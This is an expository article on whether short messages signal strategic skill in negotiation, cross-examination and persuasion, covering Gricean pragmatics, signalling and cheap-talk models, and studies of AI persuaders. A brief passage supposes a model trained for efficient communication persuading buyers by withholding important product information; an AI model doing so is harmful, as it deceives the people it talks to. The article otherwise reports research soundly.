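# Concision as a Sign of Strategic Skill in Adversarial Dialogue

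## What it means to read skill from short messages

Adversarial dialogue is an exchange in words between parties whose goals conflict at least in part, such as a negotiation, a courtroom cross-examination or a game of deception. One tempting claim is that shorter messages in these exchanges indicate a more competent agent. An agent here is any person or computer program that takes part with goals of its own. Competence means strategic competence, the ability to reach one's own goals against others who are pursuing theirs, measured by outcomes such as wins, payoffs and changed minds.

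Suppose two buyers write to the seller of a van priced at 4,800 pounds. One sends eight words: "I can pay 4,000 today. That is final." The other sends eighty: "Thanks for showing me the van on Saturday. I liked it, but the mechanic I spoke to thinks the clutch will need replacing within a year, which would cost me about 600, and two similar vans are listed nearby for 4,200 and 4,300. I could stretch to 4,000 if we can settle it today, since I have the cash ready and could collect it this evening. If that is too low, tell me what figure would work for you instead."

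Both buyers offer the same sum on the same day. The short message might come from a seasoned negotiator with another van lined up, or from someone who has done no homework, has no argument to make and is bluffing. The long message shows preparation, and the seller can check the listings and the price of a clutch. But it also reveals that the buyer liked the van and would have to "stretch", and it invites the seller to name a higher figure. An observer learns mostly from the content of these messages, which is only loosely tied to their length. A third buyer could write "Would 4,000 be okay? I could go higher." This message is also eight words long, but it is a very weak opening because it offers to pay more before the seller has replied.

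### Three versions of the claim

The claim that shorter messages indicate a more competent agent can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that brevity causes success, that it accompanies success, or that observers believe it shows skill.

If brevity causes success, the eighty-word buyer would get a better price by cutting the message down. To show this, an experimenter has to change the length and nothing else, which is hard to do with language. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) explain in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that features of a text tend to occur together, so a plain comparison of texts with and without one feature also picks up the effects of the others. For instance, machine-written text with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and readers react to both.

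To address this, they define an isolated effect. They split each text into the feature of interest, *a* (1 if the message is short, 0 if it is long), and everything else about it, *c*. Y(*a*, *c*) is the outcome when a person reads that text. The isolated effect is the average of Y(1, *c*) − Y(0, *c*) across readers, with the same mix of *c* for short and long messages.

Estimating this from existing texts requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that both values of the feature must have some chance of occurring, whatever the rest of the text is like. Length makes that condition very hard to meet. Eight words are too few to mention a clutch, a repair bill, two rival vans and an offer of cash. Once *c* includes the arguments, it nearly fixes the length, leaving little to compare. An experimenter can partly solve this with a content-preserving rewrite, which changes the wording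 but keeps the message's claims, questions, requests and proposals. The eighty-word message could be cut to about forty words this way, but not to eight.

Brevity could also accompany success without contributing to it. A buyer with a better van waiting elsewhere has less need to explain and can also hold out for a lower price. Making that buyer write longer messages might not change the price. An observer who only wants to identify the skilled party doesn't need to know whether brevity causes success, but does need records of many agents in the same setting, with their message lengths and results. A convenient summary is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often skilled agents show a feature as unskilled ones do. If 60% of skilled negotiators write short messages and 40% of unskilled ones do, the ratio is 1.5, and an observer who began at even odds should now put the chance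 of skill at 60%. A ratio of 1 means the feature is not evidence either way. Signalling theory, which studies when a display is hard enough to fake that others can believe it, offers reasons why the ratio might differ from 1.

Such records can mislead, because short messages don't always reflect the speaker's own skill. A party may say less because they are already winning and have less left to say. A witness's short answers may also reflect a lawyer's skill. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, a framework for scoring moves in cross-examination, acknowledge that witnesses in famous trials may have had extensive preparation, which could make their answers more concise or restrained.

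An experimenter can test whether observers believe brevity shows skill by showing people messages of different lengths and asking them to rate the writers, without knowing who won. Psychologists use the lens model, associated with Egon Brunswik, to separate this question from whether brevity actually indicates skill. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's parts: cues the observer can see, such as message length; the hidden quality the observer wants to know, here strategic competence; and the observer's judgement of that quality. A cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the quality, and its utilisation is the strength of its relation to the judgement. Observers can rely heavily on a cue with no validity, as in a superstition, or overlook one with high validity. Cues also correlate with one another, so people who seem to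 be rewarding brevity may be responding to the firmness that came with it.

The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. If sellers take terseness for strength, they will give way to terse buyers, skilled or not, and brevity will then cause success. This is one reason to separate what a writer does from what a reader perceives, a distinction central to *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020). The paper argues that anyone estimating the effect of a writer's choice must consider how readers perceive it. For example, a seller may read a message as rude when the buyer meant it to be crisp.

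### What to count

"Short" can refer to the number of words per message, the number of messages, the number of turns or the total number of words. A turn is everything one party sends before the other replies, so three quick messages in a row make one turn. Four invented buyers show how far the measures can diverge:

| Buyer | Messages | Turns | Words per message | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
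| A | 4 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 30 | 270 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 8 | 320 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Among four buyers, A sends the fewest messages, B takes the fewest turns, C writes the shortest messages and D uses the fewest words overall. A study could call any of them terse. The number of turns depends on both parties. Total words depend on when the talk stops, so a buyer who gets the price at the first attempt will have a low total because the attempt succeeded. Words per message is the measure most nearly under one agent's control, and it is what most people seem to mean by terseness. A terse agent is therefore one whose visible messages are short compared with those of others in the same setting.

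Concision means using few words for the content conveyed, whereas brevity means using few words regardless of content. A forty-word version of the long message about the van would be concise without being especially brief, while the buyer who offers to "go higher" is brief but conveys little that helps. Conveyed content includes what the reader infers. The linguist Stephen Levinson, surveying open problems in the study of language use, describes speech as slow to produce and quick to understand, and treats meaning more than one says as a way around this bottleneck. By writing "That is final," the buyer conveys a readiness to walk away without stating it. Concision is therefore harder to measure than brevity, because a count of stated facts leaves out whatever the writer left to inference.

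The average number of words per message does not capture silence, even though a buyer who leaves a counter-offer unanswered for three days has made a move, perhaps an effective one.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation generally follow a cooperative principle, making the contribution that the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under its maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice called the second half disputable, since excess information might merely waste time, though it can also confuse hearers or set them looking for a point that isn't there. He listed "Be brief" separately, under manner, which covers how people say things. A speaker can follow one rule without the other, by giving exactly the right information in a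 rambling way or by being very brief and leaving out what the listener needs.

Grice illustrated his maxim of quantity with the example of mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six. The job determines the number, and both people want the job done. In a haggle, no shared job determines how much each side should say. The van seller would most like to know the highest price the buyer would pay, and a buyer who supplied everything the seller needed would reveal that figure and end up paying it. Grice had considered treating conversation as something like a contract between helpers, but conceded that quarrels fit the idea badly.

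A perjury case shows what happens to the maxim when goals conflict. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) discusses the cross-examination of a defendant named Bronston, whom a prosecutor asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true but led listeners to conclude, falsely, that he had never had one himself. A court convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Asher and Lascarides call such a move rhetorically cooperative because it looks like the answer a helpful speaker would give, though the speaker does not share the questioner's aim. The misleading answer was twelve words long, when the candid one would have been "yes".

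The same answer can inform one listener and mislead another. Berstler (2024), in *The Grice Is Right*, imagines a cryptocurrency mogul whose lawyer asks whether he has personal accounts in Hong Kong. The mogul answers that his company had one there for about six months, and the lawyer correctly infers that he has none. He later gives a journalist the same answer about Switzerland, where he does have personal accounts and uses them to launder money. The length of the answers doesn't show which one is deceptive. Berstler concludes that Grice should have started from a weaker assumption, that speakers aim to *appear* to be exchanging information cooperatively. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on earlier work by Asher and Lascarides, keeps more of Grice's view and argues that linguistic cooperation remains essential even where the parties' other preferences clash. On either account,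 the listener has some expectation of how much a cooperative speaker would say, and an opponent can exploit that expectation.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that in adversarial talk, speakers can use Grice's maxims to seem credible. Saying less or more than expected can hurt credibility. Grice's example of saying too little is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance, so any reader gathers that the candidate is no good at philosophy. His example of saying too much is a speaker who, asked whether something is so, gives so many assurances and so much evidence that the listener begins to doubt it. Saying the right amount doesn't determine who gains, either. Zheng and colleagues point out that "yes" and "no" are equally cooperative answers to "Are you taking any medication?" but can affect the speaker's case quite differently.

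Their framework adapts an earlier formal model of talk between opponents, Message Exchange Games, in which a third party called the jury scores every turn:

score = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × prospect of winning

This model has no term for message length, so length can matter only through its effect on the other terms. For example, a short answer may help the speaker by leaving fewer statements to contradict later, or hurt the speaker by seeming evasive and reducing their credibility. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

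### Agents, reward models and automated judges

The parties to an adversarial dialogue may now be software. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, sending messages or operating other programs and responding to the replies or results.

Many language-model agents write out private reasoning before they act, but the other party sees only the message that follows. An agent that sends "I can pay 4,000 today. That is final." may first have written several thousand words estimating the seller's minimum, or none. If a researcher counted that reasoning, some of the tersest agents would be the wordiest. Human negotiators also prepare in private but rarely leave a transcript, whereas an agent's operator can often read at least part of its reasoning. The opponent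 usually has to judge the agent from its messages alone.

Reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, do some of the judging. In the usual method, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, people compare answers in pairs, and developers fit a model that gives every answer a score, *r*. Under the common Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score well. The score therefore stands in for human approval, including any length bias, which is a preference for longer or shorter text that quality does not justify.

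An automated judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. It needs no special training, only the outputs and instructions for judging them.

Evaluators, who test what models can do, need to know whether message length indicates skill. They may underrate an agent that wins with eight-word offers if they mistake long, fluent argument for strategic ability, or credit an agent that has nothing to say because they admire terseness. Trainers risk teaching a model to write at whatever length earns reward, whether or not that length helps it bargain or argue. Overseers, who monitor agents at work and choose which ones to check more closely, must decide before they know the outcome. A terse agent gives them less to read and fewer statements to check, and they have to judge whether that alone justifies a closer look.

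## When a short message can be reliable evidence of skill

Suppose 30% of the agents in a market are skilled negotiators, and that 60% of the skilled ones write briefly, against 40% of the unskilled ones. Among 100 agents, 18 of the 30 skilled and 28 of the 70 unskilled will send short messages. Someone who receives a short message is dealing with one of those 46 agents, so the chance of skill is 18/46, or about 39%. The same sum can be done in odds:

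odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio = (30/70) × 1.5 ≈ 0.64, or about 39%

A long message lowers the chance of skill to 12/54, or about 22%.

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, since most agents who write briefly are still unskilled. Raising an observer's estimate that an agent is skilled from 30% to 80% would take a ratio above 9. For example, if 60% of skilled agents wrote briefly, only about 6% of unskilled agents could. Reading ten short messages from the same agent doesn't help much either. If the agent habitually writes briefly, the later messages are predictable from the first, so multiplying by 1.5 for each message would count one habit ten times.

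The ratio can also change if unskilled agents notice that short messages earn respect and copy the style. Suppose 60% of them come to write briefly too. Then 18 skilled and 42 unskilled agents send short messages, and the chance that a short message comes from a skilled agent is 18/60, the same 30% the observer started with. If all 70 unskilled agents copied the style, the chance would fall to 18/88, about 20%, and brevity would be evidence against skill. Brevity can therefore remain good evidence only if something stops unskilled agents from copying it.

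### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when a signal isn't worth copying. In its example, an employer can see job applicants' education but not their productivity, which education doesn't affect. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs less productive applicants *y* and more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

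Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* therefore raises an applicant's pay by 1. Less productive applicants won't bother if *y*\* is more than 1, and more productive ones will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. For any *y*\* between 1 and 2, the two groups behave differently and the employer's belief about them proves correct. The general condition is:

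cost to the skilled < benefit of seeming skilled < cost to the unskilled

A signal can be easier for skilled people to send and still fail to identify them. Spence points out that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not separate productive applicants from the rest, and three would not be worth it to the productive applicants.

A signal can also stop carrying information because everyone sends it. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with less education than *y*\* is unproductive and that everyone else is of average productivity. If 70% of applicants are unproductive, the average is 1.3, so everybody will pay up to 0.3 for education to avoid a wage of 1. This can last even if education costs productive and unproductive applicants the same. Similarly, everyone in a trade could keep writing tersely because long messages look amateurish, and hardly anyone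 would send the long message that might prove that belief wrong.

### Does brevity meet the condition?

One argument that brevity meets Spence's condition is that choosing what to omit takes skill. Suppose a van seller gives buyers an extra 200 pounds off if their brevity makes them seem experienced. A skilled buyer can tell that this seller won't respond to an argument about the clutch, and loses perhaps 50 pounds by leaving it out. An unskilled buyer can't tell which arguments matter, cuts the wrong ones and loses 300. Only the skilled buyer gains by being brief, so the condition holds.

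But an unskilled buyer who has done no research has no arguments to leave out. This buyer loses nothing by making an eight-word offer, and may even benefit from having no room to admit to liking the van. The unskilled buyer therefore loses less by being brief than the skilled buyer does, whereas brevity would signal skill only if the skilled buyer lost less.

Language models provide some evidence of a different kind, because they have tended to write more when unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible. The researchers counted an answer as verbose if it ran to more than three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained, which if anything favours long responses. Concise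 answers still scored about 12 points higher on average, and 20 points higher on questions about research papers. The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models, and found that it rose with the length of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that verbosity starts with a model's choice of first word. When a model gives one answer a high probability, it writes that answer and stops. When the probabilities are spread over many openings, it tends to pick a safe one, such as the start of the question repeated back, and then has to finish the sentence. One model, asked for the size of a dataset, wrote "It is very large" when the correct answer was 3029. Zhang and colleagues also tried passing a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose answer, which gave better results for the money than choosing between the two models at random.

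Like a poker player's tell, verbosity of this kind can be informative without meeting Spence's condition, as long as the agent doesn't control it. But the finding is better evidence about which of a model's answers to trust than about which model is better. The least verbose model, llama3-70b, was verbose in about 14% of its answers, while GPT-4o was verbose in 29% and still scored higher on all five sets of questions. Hard questions may also have caused both the long answers and the mistakes. And every correct answer was at most three words long, so any further words were unnecessary. In a negotiation, an added reason or counter-offer may be useful.

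The main argument against brevity as a signal is that it is easy to copy. Anyone running a model can instruct it to "Reply in under ten words." The models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 followed such instructions unevenly, and mistral-7b gave verbose answers 41% to 64% of the time, depending on the questions. But the study's limit of three tokens was very tight, and an operator can have the model try again whenever a message runs over. This is almost as easy for an unskilled agent as for a skilled one, so brevity by itself fails Spence's condition. Concision is harder to fake because the agent has to know which facts matter, but an observer also has to know this to recognise it.

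### Countersignalling: leaving out the proof

In Spence's model, the strongest people send the signal. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) explains why they sometimes don't, which it calls countersignalling. In its example, a job candidate decides whether to mention good school grades. Weak candidates are worth 400 to the employer, middling ones 700 and strong ones 900. Middling and strong candidates have good grades, while weak ones would have to lie, at a cost of at least 300. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends strong candidates, never recommends weak ones and recommends middling ones half the time.

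Suppose the interviewer expects only middling candidates to mention their grades. A middling candidate who mentions them gets 700. One who stays quiet looks strong after a good reference and weak after a bad one, and gets only (900 + 400)/2 = 650 on average. A strong candidate can count on a good reference, and gets 900 by staying quiet but only 700 by mentioning grades. The interviewer's expectation is therefore correct. It remains correct even if the boss misjudges weak and strong candidates a quarter of the time, because a strong candidate who stays quiet then gets 712.50 on average, still more than 700.

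Weak job candidates are quiet as well as strong ones, so an interviewer needs a reference to tell them apart. In the same way, an eight-word offer may show confidence if the seller has heard that the buyer has bought thirty vans. The same offer from a stranger could come from a very skilled buyer or a very unskilled one.

Feltovich and colleagues tested whether people would learn to behave like this. Students, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played strong, middling or weak candidates and chose whether to get a good grade before taking a test. Strong players always passed, middling ones passed half the time and weak ones always failed. By the last three rounds, strong players chose the good grade 56% of the time, even though the grade earned them a small bonus. In a comparison game with random test results, they chose it 95% of the time. Middling players chose it 75%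 of the time in the main game, but their difference from strong players was not statistically reliable when the researchers compared whole sessions.

Those last rounds also show that an omission reveals little on its own. Players went without the good grade 91 times, and strong players accounted for 21 of those cases, or 23%, slightly less than their 25% share of all players. Among players who passed the test, about 64% of those without the good grade would have been strong, compared with 50% of everyone who passed. A computer played the employers, so the experiment doesn't show whether human employers would draw this conclusion.

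### Cheap talk: words that cost nothing

Anyone can write "That is final", and the seller cannot check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender with information that a receiver needs before acting. They showed that the sender will in effect report only a range containing the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver learns more when their preferences are more alike.

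Suppose a mechanic knows what repairs a van needs. The cost could be anything from nothing to 1,000 pounds, with every amount equally likely. The customer wants to spend exactly what is needed, but the mechanic would like 100 pounds more than that. If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would inflate them, so the customer can't trust them. But the customer can trust a vaguer message, either "small job" for repairs under 300 pounds or "big job" for repairs over 300. The customer responds by spending the middle of the range, 150 or 650 pounds. If the van needs exactly 300 pounds of work, the mechanic would like the customer to spend 400, and both responses miss that by 250. If the repairs cost less than 300, the mechanic prefers the customer to spend 150, and if they cost more, 650, so the mechanic has no reason to lie.

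If the mechanic wanted only 20 pounds extra, as many as five ranges could work. If the mechanic wanted at least 250 pounds extra, no division into ranges would work, and the customer would do best to ignore the mechanic.

In this example, two words convey everything the mechanic can credibly say. A ten-page letter would add nothing unless the customer could check some of it. The message is vague because the parties' interests differ, and a brilliant mechanic would face the same limit as a poor one. Cheap-talk models therefore give no reason to treat length as evidence of skill. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme case, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss and any equilibrium leaves both sides no better off than if the sender had babbled. In a haggle, though, both sides lose if a good deal falls through, so "That is final" can still carry some information.

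### Disclosure: silence as bad news

Some claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where senders can lie freely, at one extreme and disclosure models, where they can withhold information but not lie, at the other. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who holds several facts about a product and chooses which to reveal. If revealing them is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer will assume the missing facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

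Suppose every van seller has an inspection report. The seller with the best report will show it. Buyers then know that any hidden report is second best or worse, so the seller with the second-best report gains by showing it too. This continues until only the seller with the worst report has nothing to gain by showing it. A message that leaves out the report is therefore evidence that the van is in poor condition.

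This changes if the buyer has limited attention. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the available facts. The salesman then reports the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported. If a buyer has time for three facts and hears "new clutch, one owner, working radio", the radio suggests that the salesman had nothing better left to mention. A short message isn't bad news if it includes as many facts as the buyer can take in, but a salesman who offers only one fact when there was room for three leads the buyer to assume the worst about the other two.

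Real people see through omissions less often than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a simple game revealed good information and withheld bad information, and that without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what was missing. Leaving something out can therefore help a speaker against inexperienced opponents.

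### Where the predictions conflict

The models give different readings of the same short message, depending partly on what the receiver already knows about the sender.

| Model | Short message from a stranger | Short message from someone with a strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signalling | Suggests skill only if copying costs the unskilled more than it gains them | The same |
| Countersignalling | Could come from a very strong or a very weak agent | Suggests confidence |
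| Cheap talk | Its length reveals nothing | Its length adds nothing to the record |
| Disclosure | Suggests the sender has no good evidence to show | Still counts against the sender if checkable evidence is missing |

The sharpest conflict is between countersignalling and disclosure. An experienced buyer who makes an offer without showing any rival listings may be confident, or may have none to show. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that the correct interpretation depends on how impressive the missing evidence would be and on what else the receiver knows.

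In one model, lecturers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above some cutoff, say 1/3, have a PhD. Students form their own impression of each lecturer, which is more likely to be favourable if the lecturer is good. If nobody mentions having a PhD, the weakest PhD holder can expect a rating of 4/9 and the best a rating of 2/3. The weakest has the most to gain by mentioning it, so students who hear a lecturer do so will suspect that the lecturer is the weakest PhD holder and give a rating of 1/3. That is lower than 4/9, so every PhD holder does better by keeping quiet. Without the students' own impressions, this reasoning fails and lecturers reveal their PhDs.

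The theory predicts that people will mention a qualification less often where it is common. Harbaugh and To tested this in 26 economics departments at California's public universities. Professors in departments with doctoral programmes, where a PhD is less remarkable, were less likely to use titles such as "Dr" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

In the van sale, almost any serious buyer could find two similar vans online, so a buyer with a good reputation loses little by not mentioning them. A signed offer from another seller at 3,900 pounds would be rarer and more valuable. If the buyer doesn't mention one, the seller can reasonably assume the buyer doesn't have one.

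### Other reasons for brevity

Agents may also write briefly because their operator pays for each word or sets a limit, or because developers penalised length during training. If these constraints make skilled and unskilled agents alike write briefly, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

Partners who have dealt with each other before can rely on shared conventions. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, give the example of arranging to meet a guest on a patio. The guest also needs to know the building and floor the first time, but "on the patio" is enough the next time. The researchers trained models to do something similar in a game where a speaker describes one of four pictures for a listener to pick out, and each picture comes up several times. In training, the speaker produced several descriptions of the same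 picture and learned to prefer the shortest one that led to a correct guess over the others.

When the trained speaker played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, the descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker kept the words that had worked and dropped details that were no longer needed. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster than they would to a speaker that didn't adapt.

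Both parts of the training mattered. A speaker trained only on success was accurate, but its messages became 7% longer over the game. A speaker trained only to use fewer words produced short messages, but another model, acting as the listener, did little better than guessing. The second result supports the view that concision is harder to copy than brevity.

This game shows that a short message can depend on the history between two parties, but not that brevity helps against an opponent, because its players want the same thing. Two dealers who have traded vans for years may settle a price in five words, and an observer who hasn't seen their earlier deals could mistake familiarity for skill.

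An agent may also write briefly because it has nothing to say. If this is more common among unskilled agents, more of them will write short messages, which can push the likelihood ratio below 1. Or the agent may be brief because it is hiding something. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to communicate efficiently could persuade someone to buy a product in a short exchange by withholding important information about it. Hiding a fault successfully takes some strategic competence, but even an unskilled seller can leave the fault out of a message. Games of deception can help to answer the separate question of whether liars generally write less than honest speakers.

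A seller who receives an eight-word offer can often learn more by asking, "Why 4,000?" A prepared buyer can send the two listings within a minute, while an unprepared buyer would have to find them first. Some skilled buyers refuse to answer because an explanation could weaken their position, so a refusal is harder to interpret than a good answer.

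## How length affects the persuasion of people

A buyer who gives reasons for an offer is trying to change the seller's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after written conversations. They studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were AI models or humans, including some champion debaters. In one experiment, the researchers also made the AI write short messages to see how much less persuasive it became.

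### AI against debaters and canvassers

Three of the four experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns, where a turn is a message from the participant and the persuader's reply. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. If both groups began at 40, and the persuaded group finished at 52 and the control group at 41, the effect would be 11 points.

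In every group except the randomly chosen laypeople, the human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best four won prizes of 250 to 1,000 pounds. But the participants gained nothing by keeping their opinions, and no rival argued the other side, so these conversations are only mildly adversarial.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
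| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 |

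The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any of these groups. The researchers told all the models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by giving information. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. The most persuasive individual human, a coached debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points.

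The AI also wrote longer messages, averaging 294 words to the elite debaters' 54, and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds. Someone who judged persuasive skill by brevity would have wrongly ranked the debaters above the AI.

### Capping the AI's messages

To find out how much the AI's lead depended on its output, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a constrained version that had to write about as much as a debater, and about as slowly. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

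target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words, and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply.

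The length cap made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive. The AI had beaten the coached debaters by 4.1 points without the cap, but with it the difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead).

This is good evidence that being brief can make a persuader less effective, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the cap made replies slower as well as shorter. A reply that takes a minute and a half gives the participant time to think of objections or lose interest. Testing an AI that sent long messages slowly and another that sent short ones at once could separate the two effects, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither. They could rule out that the unconstrained AI was more persuasive only because it kept people talking longer, since its conversations averaged 6.5 turns and the constrained AI's averaged 6.4.

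The cap also changed what the AI said. The researchers used an automated system to find every checkable claim and search the web for evidence about it. "Two similar vans are on sale nearby for 4,200 and 4,300" would count as checkable, but "4,000 is a fair price" wouldn't. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. The cap was therefore very different from a content-preserving rewrite, which would have kept all 37.

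Multiplying words per message by turns gives a rough idea of how much each persuader wrote in a conversation, and how many words it used for each claim:

| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | about 50 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | about 30 |
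| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 | under 5 | about 60 |

The constrained AI used about a fifth as many words as the unconstrained AI but lost only about 30% of the persuasive effect, so most of that effect didn't require 1,900 words. Measured by claims per word, the constrained AI was also the most concise of the three. But the unconstrained AI persuaded people more, and the debaters did as well as the constrained AI with half as many claims per word. In these conversations, giving more information helped a persuader more than giving it concisely.

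The same models wrote both the long and the short messages, so the cap did not reduce their knowledge or reasoning. An observer who saw only the short messages would have underrated the models, judging them about as persuasive as a good debater.

### Claims and words

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how many claims it could fit into a conversation. One of two predictions they tested was that the cap would mainly lower participants' opinion of the information they received. As predicted, ratings of how strong the persuader's arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how far participants felt understood and enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. Participants also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human than the unconstrained one.

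The other prediction was that persuaders who made more claims would have larger effects. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the humans alone and among the AI versions alone. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. When they analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. Extra words should therefore help less when they add no claims.

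The R² of 0.89 is less decisive than it sounds because it describes 13 averages, which smooth out nearly all the differences between individual people. The number of claims is much less useful for predicting whether a particular participant will change their mind. The researchers also didn't assign the number of claims at random. World-class debaters make more claims than random laypeople, but they differ in many other ways too.

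The coached debaters made fewer than half as many claims as the constrained AI but persuaded people equally well. If only the number of claims mattered, the constrained AI should have been more persuasive, so something else must have helped the debaters or held the constrained AI back. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, the humans were 1.4 points ahead, although this could be due to chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the constrained AI.

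During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, going from about three per conversation to between four and five. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain may not be real. But they still made far fewer claims than the AI, which made 37 per conversation, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from writing more.

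Participants responded to claims whether or not they were true. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). In the van sale, a seller who can't check the price of a clutch may give a false repair estimate as much weight as a true one.

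Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case, a larger number might make it more likely that one of them suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but which one is right affects what a persuader can cut. If it is the second, a skilled persuader who already knows the listener could make only the claim that suits them.

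An earlier set of experiments gives better evidence that information itself matters, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 models that discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK, and counts the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Some of the eight sets of instructions told the model to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or ask about the participant's views before arguing. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could had an average effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight.

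Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in effects between all the conditions tested, which also differed in the model, its training and how much information it had about the participant. Among models that got their later training from AI developers rather than from the researchers, the estimate was 75%. These percentages, like the R² of 0.89, describe differences between conditions and give little information about individuals. Instructions to use evidence may have changed the tone or order of the arguments as well as the number of claims.

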